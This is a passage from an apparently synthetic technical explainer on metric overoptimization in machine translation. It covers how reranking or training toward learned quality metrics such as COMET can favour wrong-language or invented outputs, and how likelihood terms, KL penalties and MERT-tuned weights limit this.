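# Keeping model likelihood or a KL penalty when optimizing toward learned text metrics

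## Translation models, learned metrics and what goes wrong when a metric is the target

Current machine translation systems are neural networks that write a translation piece by piece. Researchers pay people to rate the translations, but because that is slow and expensive, they also use automatic metrics. Many of these, including COMET, BLEURT and MetricX, are learned metrics, which are neural networks trained on past human ratings to predict the rating a person would give a new translation.

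A learned metric can also serve as a target. A developer can generate several candidate translations and keep the one that scores best (reranking), or train the translation model to produce outputs that score well. Either method can improve the translations up to a point, after which the score keeps rising while independently judged quality falls. This is called overoptimization. One way to limit it is to penalize outputs that are unlikely under the starting model, p₀, which is the translation model before any optimization toward the metric.

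### What a translation model finds likely

A translation model produces an output y for a source sentence x one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole output is the product of these step probabilities. Its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms:

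log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log p(y_J | y₁ … y_J₋₁, x)

The final token y_J marks the end of the sentence. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Every term is negative, so each additional token lowers the total.

It is infeasible to list every possible output and take the most probable one, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more outputs of 20 tokens or fewer than there are atoms in the observable universe. The usual approximation is beam search. A beam of size 10 keeps ten partial translations, extends each with every possible next token, adds the new log-probabilities, and discards all but the ten best results. It stops when the best of the ten is complete. A beam of size 1 is greedy search. Sampling instead draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. According to *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*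 (2022), beam search tends to return similar candidates, while sampling gives more varied ones, which is useful when choosing among them.

Searching more thoroughly for a translation model's most probable output can make its translations worse. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) showed this with an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the most probable output. Log-probability can only fall as an output grows, so the search can abandon any partial translation that has already dropped below the best complete one. On 2,169 English sentences with a standard English–German model, the most probable output was the empty string for 51.8% of them. BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with a human translation, was 30.3 for beam search of size 10 and 2.1 for exact search. Beam search's translations stayed usable because it missed the most probable output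 for 57.7% of the sentences.

An empty output can be more likely than a good translation because a translation's probability shrinks with every token. Take a good translation of 30 tokens, each with probability 0.9. Its log-probability is 30 × ln 0.9, or −3.16 nats, which is a probability of 4.2%. The empty output consists only of the end marker, so it is more likely than the translation if the model gives that marker more than 4.2% at the first step. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) attributes part of the problem to label smoothing, a common training technique that moves some probability away from the correct token, and estimates that it lowers the probability of each correct token by about 5 percentage points. If each token in the example has probability 0.85 instead of 0.9, the threshold for the end marker falls to 0.8%. The problem should be worse for longer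 sentences, and Stahlberg and Byrne found that the empty output was the most likely one for almost every source sentence above 40 tokens.

Exact search is biased toward short outputs in general, so forbidding the empty string does not fix the problem. When outputs had to be at least a quarter of the source length, many were still only 30 to 50% of it. Length normalization, which divides the log-probability by the output length, did better. On the part of the test set where the comparison could be run, it raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, still slightly below the 37.0 of plain beam search. Correcting for length alone therefore leaves some mismatch between probability and quality. Ordinary beam search has a milder form of the same bias. In the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), one model's BLEU score peaks at a beam of 10, and with larger beams the outputs become too short.

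### How learned metrics work, and what they miss

The training data for learned metrics come mostly from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, where people rate the outputs of competing systems. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the three rating methods used. In direct assessment (DA), mostly non-expert raters give each translation a number from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error, and the score is a sum of penalties, generally 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), expert raters mark errors and also give an overall number from 0 to 100. DA ratings cover nearly 50 language pairs, while MQM ratings cover only a handful.

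In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained a metric on such judgements, with the source, the translation and a human reference translation as inputs. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developers start from a pretrained multilingual language model, add an output layer that produces a single number, and fit that number to the human score. MetricX is built in much the same way.

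A quality estimation (QE) metric scores a translation using only the source text and the translation, without a reference. This makes it attractive as a target, because training then needs only text in the source language. However, the metric also has less information to use. In the COMET family, the QE input doesn't indicate which language the translation should be in, so Zouhar and colleagues excluded the QE version from their test of wrong-language outputs. MetricX-25 now includes the source and target language in its input.

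Using a reference does not fully protect a metric either. Zouhar and colleagues took one system's English-to-Russian translations, which averaged 0.853 on the 2022 reference-based COMET, and replaced them with other texts. Ukrainian translations of the same sentences averaged 0.797. Chinese translations averaged 0.536, higher than fluent but unrelated Russian sentences (0.463), and empty outputs averaged 0.316. For German to English, the QE version scored an empty output above the real translation in 8 of 550 cases. Errors this rare hardly matter when measuring a system, but they matter more when the metric is the target, because optimization selects for them.

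The likely reason is the training data. People rate the outputs that real systems submit, and those are usually recognizable translations. A metric has seen few examples of degenerate outputs, meaning outputs that fail as translations while scoring well. The main kinds are:

- text in the wrong language, including source text copied without translation
- missing content, with the empty output as the limit
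- added content
- repetition
- fluent text that has nothing to do with the source

Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (*MetricX-24*, 2024) tried to fill the gap with synthetic bad translations. They made damaged versions of real examples, labelled them with poor scores, and mixed a small number into the training data. They tested how often the reference-based metric ranked a damaged translation below the intact original.

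| Damage | Final training stage on MQM ratings alone | With DA ratings and synthetic examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Empty output | 51.4% | 97.3% |
| Random words | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Fluent but unrelated text | 81.0% | 98.7% |
| Part of the translation removed | 68.8% | 96.3% |
| Translation repeated twice | 87.6% | 99.4% |

The gains are large, but the test examples were made with the same methods as the training examples, so high accuracy means that the metric detects the kinds of damage its developers thought of. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) included test sets that outside teams designed to expose weaknesses. It found that current metrics were susceptible to fluent but irrelevant text and correlated poorly with human judgement for low-resource languages (those with little training data).

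### KL divergence

Log-probability measures how likely one output is. To measure how far a whole model has moved, researchers use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). Take outputs from the trained model, subtract the starting model's log-probability of each from the trained model's, and average:

KL(p ‖ p₀) = average over outputs y from p of [log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)]

Suppose a source sentence has only two possible outputs: A, a correct translation, and B, the same translation with an invented sentence at the end. The starting model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1. After training on a metric that overrates B, the model gives each 0.5. Then

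KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

If the starting model had given B a probability of only 0.001, the same move to 0.5 would produce a divergence of 2.76 nats. A model that always produced A would diverge by just 0.11 nats from the original probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise, and it grows most when the new model puts probability where the starting model put almost none.

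The KL depends on the order of the two models. Averaging over the starting model's outputs changes the first case from 0.51 nats to 0.37. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the version above the reverse KL and describes it as the one usually used as a training penalty. It is also easy to estimate, since it only requires sampling outputs from the model in training and scoring them under both models.

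### A run with no brake

In 2024 the problem showed up plainly in a set of experiments that used neither a likelihood term nor a KL penalty. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, first trained translation models on ordinary pairs of source and translation. Then they repeated a simple loop. In each round the model produced 8 sampled candidates for each of 1,024 source sentences, a QE metric scored them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the best candidate for each sentence. The updated model generated the candidates for the next round. (The method's name is RAFT, for reward-ranked fine-tuning.)

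The metric, COMET-QE-DA, scored two wrong translations of one Chinese sentence above the correct one. The correct English output, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84. A version that added five invented rules about responsible drinking scored 5.60, and a version in German scored 4.58. Any loop that keeps the highest-scoring output will discard the correct translation in favour of either of the others.

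Such outputs were rare at the start, but the loop spread them. In an idealized case, an error appears in 1% of candidates and always scores higher than the correct versions, and the model learns to reproduce its training examples perfectly. The chance that at least one of 8 candidates contains the error is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, and this becomes the model's error rate after one round. The error is then selected for 47% of sentences in the next round and 99% in the round after that. Real fine-tuning moves in smaller steps, but He and colleagues saw the same pattern in length errors and wrong-language errors, which could stay low through the early and middle rounds and then surge.

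The worst results came from NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model, in the version with 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on four low-resource directions among English, Ukrainian and Czech. They evaluated with COMET, with BLEURT (another learned metric that uses a reference) and with chrF, which only counts matching character sequences. The averages over the four directions were:

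| Model | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 71.2 | 59.4 | 39.5 |
| After the loop | 73.6 | 41.4 | 20.7 |
| After the loop, with rule-based penalties | 79.3 | 65.9 | 49.8 |

COMET scores improved, but BLEURT and chrF both collapsed, and the researchers found severe wrong-language errors when they read the outputs. The damage also varied by language pair, which the average hides. BLEURT rose from 70.2 to 72.5 for English to Ukrainian but fell from 62.7 to 33.2 for Ukrainian to English. For Czech to Ukrainian, COMET rose by 16.5 points while BLEURT dropped by 13.3.

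COMET did not detect the collapse, and He and colleagues suspect that this is because it shares blind spots with the QE metric used as the reward. The two metrics' training data make this plausible. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) says COMET-QE-DA was trained on direct assessments from 2017 to 2020, and Lavie and colleagues list WMT data from 2017 to 2019 among the sources for the COMET version used in the evaluation. BLEURT was also trained on direct assessments, so it is only partly independent. Its agreement with chrF, which has no training data, makes the collapse hard to doubt.

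That work prevented the collapse with two rules, which a program applied to each candidate. A candidate got a reward of minus infinity, and so lost to any candidate that passed, if it was in the wrong language or if the ratio of its length to the source length fell outside the range covering the most common half of the training pairs. With these rules, training produced a gain instead of a collapse, as the last row of the table shows. Professional translators also compared outputs from a different model (LLaMA-2-7B) before and after training with the rules. They judged the later outputs better than or equal to the earlier ones in 92.5% of cases from English into Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese into English. There was no human evaluation of the runs that collapsed.

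LLaMA-2-7B did not need the rules. On the same low-resource directions and with the same reward, its BLEURT rose from 58.6 to 69.6 without them and 69.5 with them. The rules also did not help NLLB-200 on high-resource languages when a different QE metric was the reward, and its BLEURT ended slightly below where it started either way. He and colleagues tentatively attribute this to other kinds of errors. Rules catch only the failures that someone has already noticed and can write a detector for. Fluent invented content of normal length passes both checks, and language detectors are unreliable for the languages with the least data.

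Newer generations of metrics and models have not closed the gap between metric scores and human judgments. In August 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) presented the WMT organisers' automatic rankings and warned that they might favour systems that rerank their outputs with metrics. In November, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system ranked first automatically in all but one language pair had done considerably worse with human raters. Overoptimization would produce this result, but the result does not prove it on its own.

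The starting model provides a more general check than a list of rules. It would presumably have given both the invented drinking advice and the German sentence a very low probability, without anyone having to foresee either error. It is weaker at catching missing content because it is itself biased toward short outputs. When the system chooses among finished candidates, the developer can add a likelihood term, so that an output that is improbable under p₀ needs a higher metric score to win. When the system trains on the metric, the developer can subtract a KL penalty from the reward, or add a likelihood loss that keeps the probability of trusted translations high.

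## The formula that joins metric score and likelihood

Reranking with a likelihood term and training with a KL penalty come from the same formula. The formula gives the distribution over translations implied by a developer's choice of metric r, starting model p₀ and weight β.

### Deriving the optimum

Take a single source sentence x, and let r(x, y) be the metric's score for an output y. Training with a KL penalty seeks the model p that maximizes

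J(p) = average over outputs y from p of r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

The weight β is the price, in metric points, of one nat of divergence. The model that maximizes J has an exact form, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Start by writing out the KL divergence and taking −β outside the average:

J(p) = −β × average over y from p of [log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x) − r(x, y)/β]

The last two terms combine, because log p₀ + r/β is the logarithm of p₀ · exp(r/β). That product is positive for every output, but its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum Z turns them into a probability distribution:

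p\*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = sum over all outputs y of p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Now log p₀ + r/β equals log p\* + log Z, and substituting this into J gives

J(p) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p\*)

The first term is the same for every model p. The KL divergence is zero when p equals p\* and positive otherwise, so p\* is the only maximizer, and the maximum is β log Z. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) obtains the same result from a more general identity and traces its history. Physicists know p\* as a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and language-model researchers mostly rediscovered it independently.

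*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same result with calculus, differentiating J with respect to each output's probability under the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. At the optimum, r − β log(p\*/p₀) has the same value for every output. A high-scoring output gains probability until the penalty for any further gain cancels its advantage in score.

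Computing Z would require summing over every possible translation, which is infeasible. Comparing two outputs a and b doesn't require it, because Z cancels. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this ratio:

p\*(a) / p\*(b) = p₀(a) / p₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Each β-point advantage in metric score multiplies an output's odds over another by e, or about 2.7. If two outputs are equally likely under the starting model, their relative odds depend only on their metric scores, even when those scores are wrong.

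### Four possible outputs

Suppose a source sentence has only four possible outputs. The metric overrates the one in the wrong language.

| Output | Probability under p₀ | Metric score | Probability under p\*, β = 0.05 | Probability under p\*, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate translation | 0.5 | 0.80 | 32.9% | 0.01% |
| Better translation | 0.3 | 0.86 | 65.5% | 3.6% |
| Wrong language | 0.001 | 0.95 | 1.3% | 96.4% |
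| Poor translation | 0.199 | 0.60 | 0.2% | almost 0 |

Only differences in score matter, so we can subtract 0.80 from each score to simplify the arithmetic. At β = 0.05 the four products are 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.500, 0.3 × e^1.2 = 0.996, 0.001 × e³ = 0.020 and 0.199 × e⁻⁴ = 0.004. They sum to 1.520, and the second product's share is 0.996 / 1.520, or about 66%.

At β = 0.05, the KL divergence from p₀ is about 0.4 nats, and most of the probability has moved from the adequate and poor translations to the better one. At β = 0.01, the divergence is about 6.5 nats, and the model almost always writes in the wrong language. The average metric score is 0.778 under p₀, 0.841 at β = 0.05 and 0.947 at β = 0.01, so a developer who chose between the two weights by the metric would choose 0.01 despite the wrong-language output.

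The failure at β = 0.01 comes from the objective. An algorithm that optimized it perfectly would produce the wrong-language output 96% of the time, though real runs with algorithms such as PPO or GRPO may stop well short of that. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about diversity. With weak regularization, the optimum itself tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region, regardless of the training algorithm.

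### From the optimum to a reranking score

Taking the logarithm of p\* and multiplying by β gives

β log p\*(y | x) = r(x, y) + β log p₀(y | x) − β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every candidate translation of x, so ranking candidates by r + β log p₀ gives the same order as ranking them by p\*. The top candidate is therefore the most probable one in the pool under p\*.

In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) start from the KL objective and derive the same rule by considering only models that always give one fixed output. Such a model gives its output y a log-probability of 0, so its divergence from p₀ is −log p₀(y), and J becomes r(y) + β log p₀(y).

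The reranking scores in the example are:

| Output | log p₀ (nats) | r + β log p₀, β = 0.05 | r + β log p₀, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate translation | −0.69 | 0.765 | 0.793 |
| Better translation | −1.20 | 0.800 | 0.848 |
| Wrong language | −6.91 | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| Poor translation | −1.61 | 0.519 | 0.584 |

The better translation ranks first only when β is between about 0.016 and 0.117. It scores 0.06 points higher than the adequate one, but its log-likelihood is lower by ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 nats, so it ranks above the adequate one when β is below 0.06/0.51, or about 0.117. It scores 0.09 points lower than the wrong-language output, but its log-likelihood is higher by ln(0.3/0.001) = 5.70 nats, so it ranks above that output when β is above 0.09/5.70, or about 0.016. The poor translation never ranks first, because the adequate one is more likely and has a higher score.

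Ichihara and colleagues also give a reason to expect the penalty to provide some protection. The model that maximizes J also maximizes the average score in the worst case, when an adversary may alter the metric's scores within limits that depend on β and p₀. The adversary can take at most −β log p₀(y) off any one output. At β = 0.05, that is 0.345 points for the wrong-language output and 0.035 for the adequate translation. Using the penalty therefore amounts to assuming that the metric can overrate unusual outputs by more than ordinary ones. The guarantee applies to sampling from p\*, and they note that it doesn't carry over directly to picking a single best output.

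### Where reranking and training part ways

A weight β that works in reranking is not necessarily safe in training, because reranking picks the most probable candidate under p\*, while a model trained to match p\* samples from the whole distribution. At β = 0.02, reranking the four outputs selects the better translation, but a model trained to the optimum at the same β would produce the wrong-language output 22% of the time. Beam search would narrow this gap, because it looks for the trained model's most probable output.

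Training and reranking also behave differently when β is very large. The trained model returns to p₀, whose samples are mostly ordinary translations. Reranking picks the most likely candidate in the pool. If the search is thorough enough, that could be the empty output, which Stahlberg and Byrne found to be the most likely output for half of their sentences.

Reranking can also choose only from its candidate pool. With eight candidates sampled from p₀, the wrong-language output appears in only 0.8% of pools (1 − 0.999⁸). Reranking at β = 0.01 can therefore return it at most 0.8% of the time, compared with 96% for the trained model. Sampling already favors outputs that are likely under the starting model, and the reranking score then favors them again.

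This double counting is easiest to see when the final choice is also random. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), the system draws N candidates from p₀ and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). The result approaches p\* as N grows, even without a likelihood term, because the draws already supply the factor p₀. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) show in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* that adding a likelihood term raises p₀ to a higher power, which sharpens the starting model's preferences. Adding β log p₀ to the score in this random selection gives a distribution proportional to p₀² · exp(r/β). In the example at β = 0.05, this lowers the probability of the better translation from 66% to 54% and raises that of the adequate one from 33% to 45%. It also has some benefit here, since it cuts the probability of the wrong-language output from 1.3% to about 0.004%.

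When the system keeps only the top candidate, how often each output was drawn matters less as the pool grows. Once the pool contains every plausible output, the frequency no longer matters, and the system selects the output where p\* is highest.

*QUEST* (Faria, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) sampled from distributions of this kind in machine translation. Its method repeatedly cuts the current translation at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and uses the metric to decide whether to keep the change. When the target is p\*, the likelihood cancels out of the decision rule, again because the proposals are sampled from the model. *QUEST* also tested a target proportional to exp(r/β), without the factor p₀. In a preliminary comparison on English–Russian, the two targets gave similar quality, and outputs were slightly more varied without p₀. This is only weak evidence that the factor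 is unnecessary, since the proposals came from the translation model in both cases.

For language models outside translation, *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) found that adding a KL term to best-of-N selection mostly did no better than selecting by reward alone. Double counting may partly explain this. A small pool of samples may contain few very unlikely outputs for the term to filter out, but the term still penalizes good candidates that are somewhat less likely than others.

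### Why β depends on the metric and on length

A value such as β = 0.05 can be interpreted only with the metric's scale. If the scores in the example ran from 0 to 100, the better translation would rank first for β between about 1.6 and 11.7, and a β of 0.05 would hardly limit the metric's influence. Adding a constant to every score has no effect, because the constant cancels when dividing by Z. Metrics also differ in how far apart they score candidates for the same sentence, so two metrics that both run from 0 to 1 can need different values of β.

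Uneven rescaling has a less predictable effect. Faria and colleagues applied a logit transformation to their QE scores before trying β values from 0.01 to 1.0. The transformation replaces a score s with log(s / (1 − s)), which stretches differences near 1. For the four outputs, it widens the gap between 0.80 and 0.86 from 0.06 to 0.43, and the gap between 0.86 and 0.95 from 0.09 to 1.13. The better translation now wins for β between about 0.20 and 0.84. The upper limit of this range is 4.2 times the lower limit, down from 7.4 times before the transformation, so no single factor converts the old β values into new ones.

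Wang and colleagues multiply the reward, not the penalty, by β, so in their paper a larger β means a weaker pull toward the starting model.

Length affects the combined score because log p₀ is a sum over tokens, while the metric score stays on the same scale however long the sentence is. Suppose a candidate omits a ten-token clause in which each token had probability 0.9. The omission raises log p₀ by 10 × 0.105 = 1.05 nats, which adds 0.053 points to the combined score at β = 0.05. If the omission lowers the metric score by less than that, reranking places the incomplete translation above the complete one.

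The KL penalty in training has no such direct bias toward short outputs. It compares log p with log p₀, and where the two models agree, the difference is zero at any length. But where they disagree, the differences accumulate. An average of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 10 tokens and 6 nats over 60, so the same β allows less change per token in long sentences. Length normalization reduces the length effect in reranking, but it ranks candidates by p₀^(1/length) · exp(r/β) instead of p\*. This weakens the starting model's influence most for the longest outputs.

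### A fixed KL budget

Instead of penalizing the divergence, a developer can maximize the average score while keeping KL(p ‖ p₀) at or below a limit Δ. The solution has the same form as p\*, with β set so that the divergence equals Δ. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives a proof based on convexity. Dymetman proves the related result that every other distribution with the same average score as p\* has a larger divergence.

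In the example, a budget of about 0.4 nats corresponds to β = 0.05, and a budget of about 6.5 nats corresponds to β = 0.01. Producing the wrong-language output every time would give a KL divergence of ln(1/0.001) = 6.9 nats, so a budget above that does not constrain the model.

The budget doesn't depend on the metric's scale, since multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the matching β by 100 and leaves p\* unchanged. β also depends on whether the budget applies to each sentence or to the average. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) limits the average divergence over all inputs, which leads to one β for everything. Limiting each sentence separately leads to a different β for each. A small budget doesn't guarantee safety, since at 1 nat the optimum in the example still gives the wrong-language output about 9% of the time.

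### How far best-of-N selection can move

Plain best-of-N selection draws N candidates from p₀ and keeps the one with the highest metric score. It has no β, but the size of the pool limits how far it can move from the starting model:

KL(best-of-N ‖ p₀) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The bound comes from replacing each score with its rank u, the fraction of the starting model's outputs that score lower. If no two outputs tie and each is very unlikely, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of N such values has density N·u^(N−1), and the divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence equals log N − (N − 1)/N, the right-hand side of the bound.

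Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs. Always choosing the better one gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, so the true divergence can't exceed that however large N is, while the formula grows without limit. They also proved that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. The formula is therefore accurate when N²δ is far below 1, but can be loose when the starting model strongly favours a few translations.

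The four outputs are a case of this kind:

| Pool size N | Wrong-language output selected | Actual KL (nats) | Bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| 128 | 12.0% | 1.52 | 3.86 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 4.15 | 5.91 |

It would take a pool of about 3,300 candidates to select the wrong-language output as often as the optimum at β = 0.01 does.

Best-of-N often gains a lot relative to its divergence from the starting model. Beirami and colleagues cite experiments in which it gave a better trade-off between divergence and win rate (how often an output beats one from the starting model) than training with a KL penalty did. Best-of-N can still fall short of p\* when the pool is small. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three outputs in which it stays well below the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence until N reaches about 50. But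 the best trade-off for the metric may not be the best for readers. In the four-output example, best-of-8 has an average score of 0.857. At the same divergence, p\* reaches 0.860 by producing the wrong-language output more than 8% of the time, ten times as often as best-of-8 does.

The bound covers a single selection from p₀. In He and colleagues' training loop, each round drew its eight candidates from the model fine-tuned in the previous round. The limit of 1.20 nats therefore applies only to the selection step within each round, and the total divergence from the original model can keep growing.

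## Adding model log-probability to quality scores when reranking

A system that already reranks needs only small changes to use the score r + β log p₀. For each source sentence it works as follows:

1. The translation model generates N candidates, by beam search or by sampling.
2. The system records each candidate's log-probability under the starting model.
3. A QE metric scores each candidate.
4. The system corrects the log-probabilities for length and brings the two sets of numbers to comparable scales.
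5. It adds them with a weight and returns the candidate with the highest total.

Step 2 adds almost no computation, because the model computes these probabilities while it writes. In *A Bayesian Optimization Approach to Machine Translation Reranking*, Cheng, Züfle and colleagues (2024) timed a pipeline with 200 sampled candidates per sentence. For 350 sentences, generation took 701 seconds and scoring with CometKiwi, a QE metric from the COMET family, took another 275 seconds. The log-probabilities added no measurable time. Many systems sample from altered probabilities, for example by excluding unlikely tokens, but they should still record the unaltered ones, since those define p₀.

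### Correcting for length and scale

Step 4 can change the winner. Suppose a pool contains a complete translation, one that drops a clause and one that adds an invented sentence:

| Candidate | Tokens | log p₀, summed | log p₀ per token | QE score | QE + 0.02 × sum | QE + 0.4 × average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20 | −6.0 | −0.300 | 0.84 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Drops a clause | 12 | −3.9 | −0.325 | 0.80 | 0.722 | 0.670 |
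| Adds a sentence | 30 | −16.5 | −0.550 | 0.86 | 0.530 | 0.640 |

QE alone selects the invented sentence. Adding the summed log-probability selects the incomplete translation, and adding the average log-probability per token selects the complete one. The average's weight of 0.4 is the sum's weight of 0.02 multiplied by 20 tokens, so both rules lower the complete translation's score by the same amount.

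*A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking* (2022) describes average log-probability per token as the standard way to rank finished beam search candidates. Yee, Ng and colleagues did not average per token when reranking in *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), because the complete candidates in their lists had roughly equal lengths.

For sampled candidates, the choice between average and summed log-probability seems to matter a good deal. Cheng and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, to compare how CometKiwi and log-probability ranked the candidates for each sentence. The correlation was 0.191 for the average and −0.090 for the sum. Ignoring ties, the average agreed with CometKiwi on the order of about 60% of candidate pairs, and the sum on about 45%.

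Averaging has its own weaknesses. It can hide a very unlikely token, such as one that begins an invented name. If 39 tokens in a 40-token output have probability 0.9 and one has probability 0.001, the average is −0.275 nats, the same as if every token had probability 0.76. Averaging can also reward padding. Suppose the complete translation above repeats itself, and the 20 repeated tokens have log-probabilities of −0.05 nats each because they are easy to predict. The average then improves from −0.300 to −0.175, while the sum falls by one nat.

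The weight can correct for any fixed difference in scale between the two scores. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (Koneru, Huck and colleagues, 2025) avoids a mismatch in scale by making both scores average log-probabilities. Its QE model gives each token a probability of being good, and the QE score is the average logarithm of those probabilities. The total is α times the translation model's average log-probability plus (1 − α) times the QE score, so α = 0.2 corresponds to a β of 0.25 QE points per nat per token.

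Another option is to standardize the scores within each pool by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. But when all the candidates are about equally good, this makes trivial differences in QE score count as much as serious ones in another sentence's pool.

### Noisy-channel reranking

Weighted sums of this kind predate learned metrics. Statistical translation systems, which came before neural ones, often scored a candidate with a log-linear model, in which a weighted sum of features is the logarithm of an unnormalized probability. The distribution p\* is also log-linear, with the metric score and log p₀ as its features.

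Early neural rerankers took their features from other models of text. *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2016) added three weighted terms to the usual log p(y | x): the log-probability of the source given the translation, the log-probability of the translation under a language model, and the translation's length.

The idea behind the backward term comes from Bayes' rule:

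p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so a system can ignore it and judge a translation by how well a backward model (the "channel") recovers the source from it and by how natural it is in the target language. The backward model should also counter the bias toward short outputs, because a translation that omits a source clause makes that clause hard to predict.

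Yee and colleagues combined the three models in one score:

log p(y | x) + λ · (log p(x | y) + log p(y))

On German–English lists of 100 candidates, the ordinary translation model alone reached 39.2 BLEU. Adding only the language model gave 40.7, adding only the backward model gave 40.5, and adding both gave 43.2. Larger lists helped the full combination most, raising its score from 40.8 with 5 candidates to 43.2 with 100, while the translation model's score alone barely changed. Yee and colleagues note that Ng and colleagues at Facebook used noisy-channel reranking in their WMT 2019 entries, which were top-ranked in four translation directions.

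Developers set the weights in various ways. *NVIDIA NeMo Neural Machine Translation Systems for English-German and English-Russian News* (2021) reranked 15 candidates and found that a λ of 0.5 to 0.7 worked well on validation data. *Facebook AI WMT21 News Translation Task Submission* (2021) used separate weights for the backward and language models, also tuned a length penalty, and searched for the weights with 1,000 random trials. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) combined 23 scores from forward, backward and language models, too many to weight by hand, so it set the weights with an algorithm called MERT.

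### How MERT finds the weights

Minimum error rate training (MERT), which Och introduced in 2003, chooses weights by the quality of the translations they rank first. Gradient-based methods don't work for this objective because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Most small changes to a weight leave every top-ranked translation the same, until a slightly larger change replaces one of them and the quality score jumps.

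Och's method relies on each candidate's total score being a weighted sum. When the weights move along one direction, each candidate's total traces a straight line, and the candidate with the highest line wins. The winner can change only where two lines cross, so it is enough to find the crossings and test one point in each interval between them.

In the four-output example from the previous section, the direction is β. Each output's line starts at its metric score and falls by −log p₀ for each unit of β. The winner changes at the two limits found earlier, β = 0.016 and β = 0.117.

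Now add another sentence with two candidates. C has a QE score of 0.82 and a log-probability of −2.0, and D has 0.78 and −1.2. Their lines cross at 0.04 / 0.8 = 0.05. If a metric with access to human references gives the scores in brackets, four evaluations cover every possible β:

| β | Winner for the original sentence | Winner for the added sentence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.016 | Wrong language (0.30) | C (0.85) | 0.575 |
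| 0.016 to 0.050 | Better translation (0.90) | C (0.85) | 0.875 |
| 0.050 to 0.117 | Better translation (0.90) | D (0.80) | 0.850 |
| Above 0.117 | Adequate translation (0.80) | D (0.80) | 0.800 |

MERT would pick a value between 0.016 and 0.050. With more features, it adjusts the weights along one direction at a time until no direction improves the result, so it may stop at a local optimum. Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling every weight doesn't change which candidates win. The references are needed only for tuning, not for running the finished reranker.

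### Four QE metrics plus log-probability

In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes and colleagues used MERT to combine log-probability with four QE metrics. Three of them (COMET-QE, TransQuest and MBART-QE) predict direct assessments, and OpenKiwi predicts MQM scores. The experiment covered two kinds of translation model:

- **Large models** for English–German and English–Russian, taken from the winning WMT 2019 entries of Ng and colleagues. Their training data were over 20 million sentence pairs and 100 million sentences of back-translated text (target-language text paired with a machine translation of it into the source language). The weights were fitted on the 2019 news test set and tested on the 2020 one.
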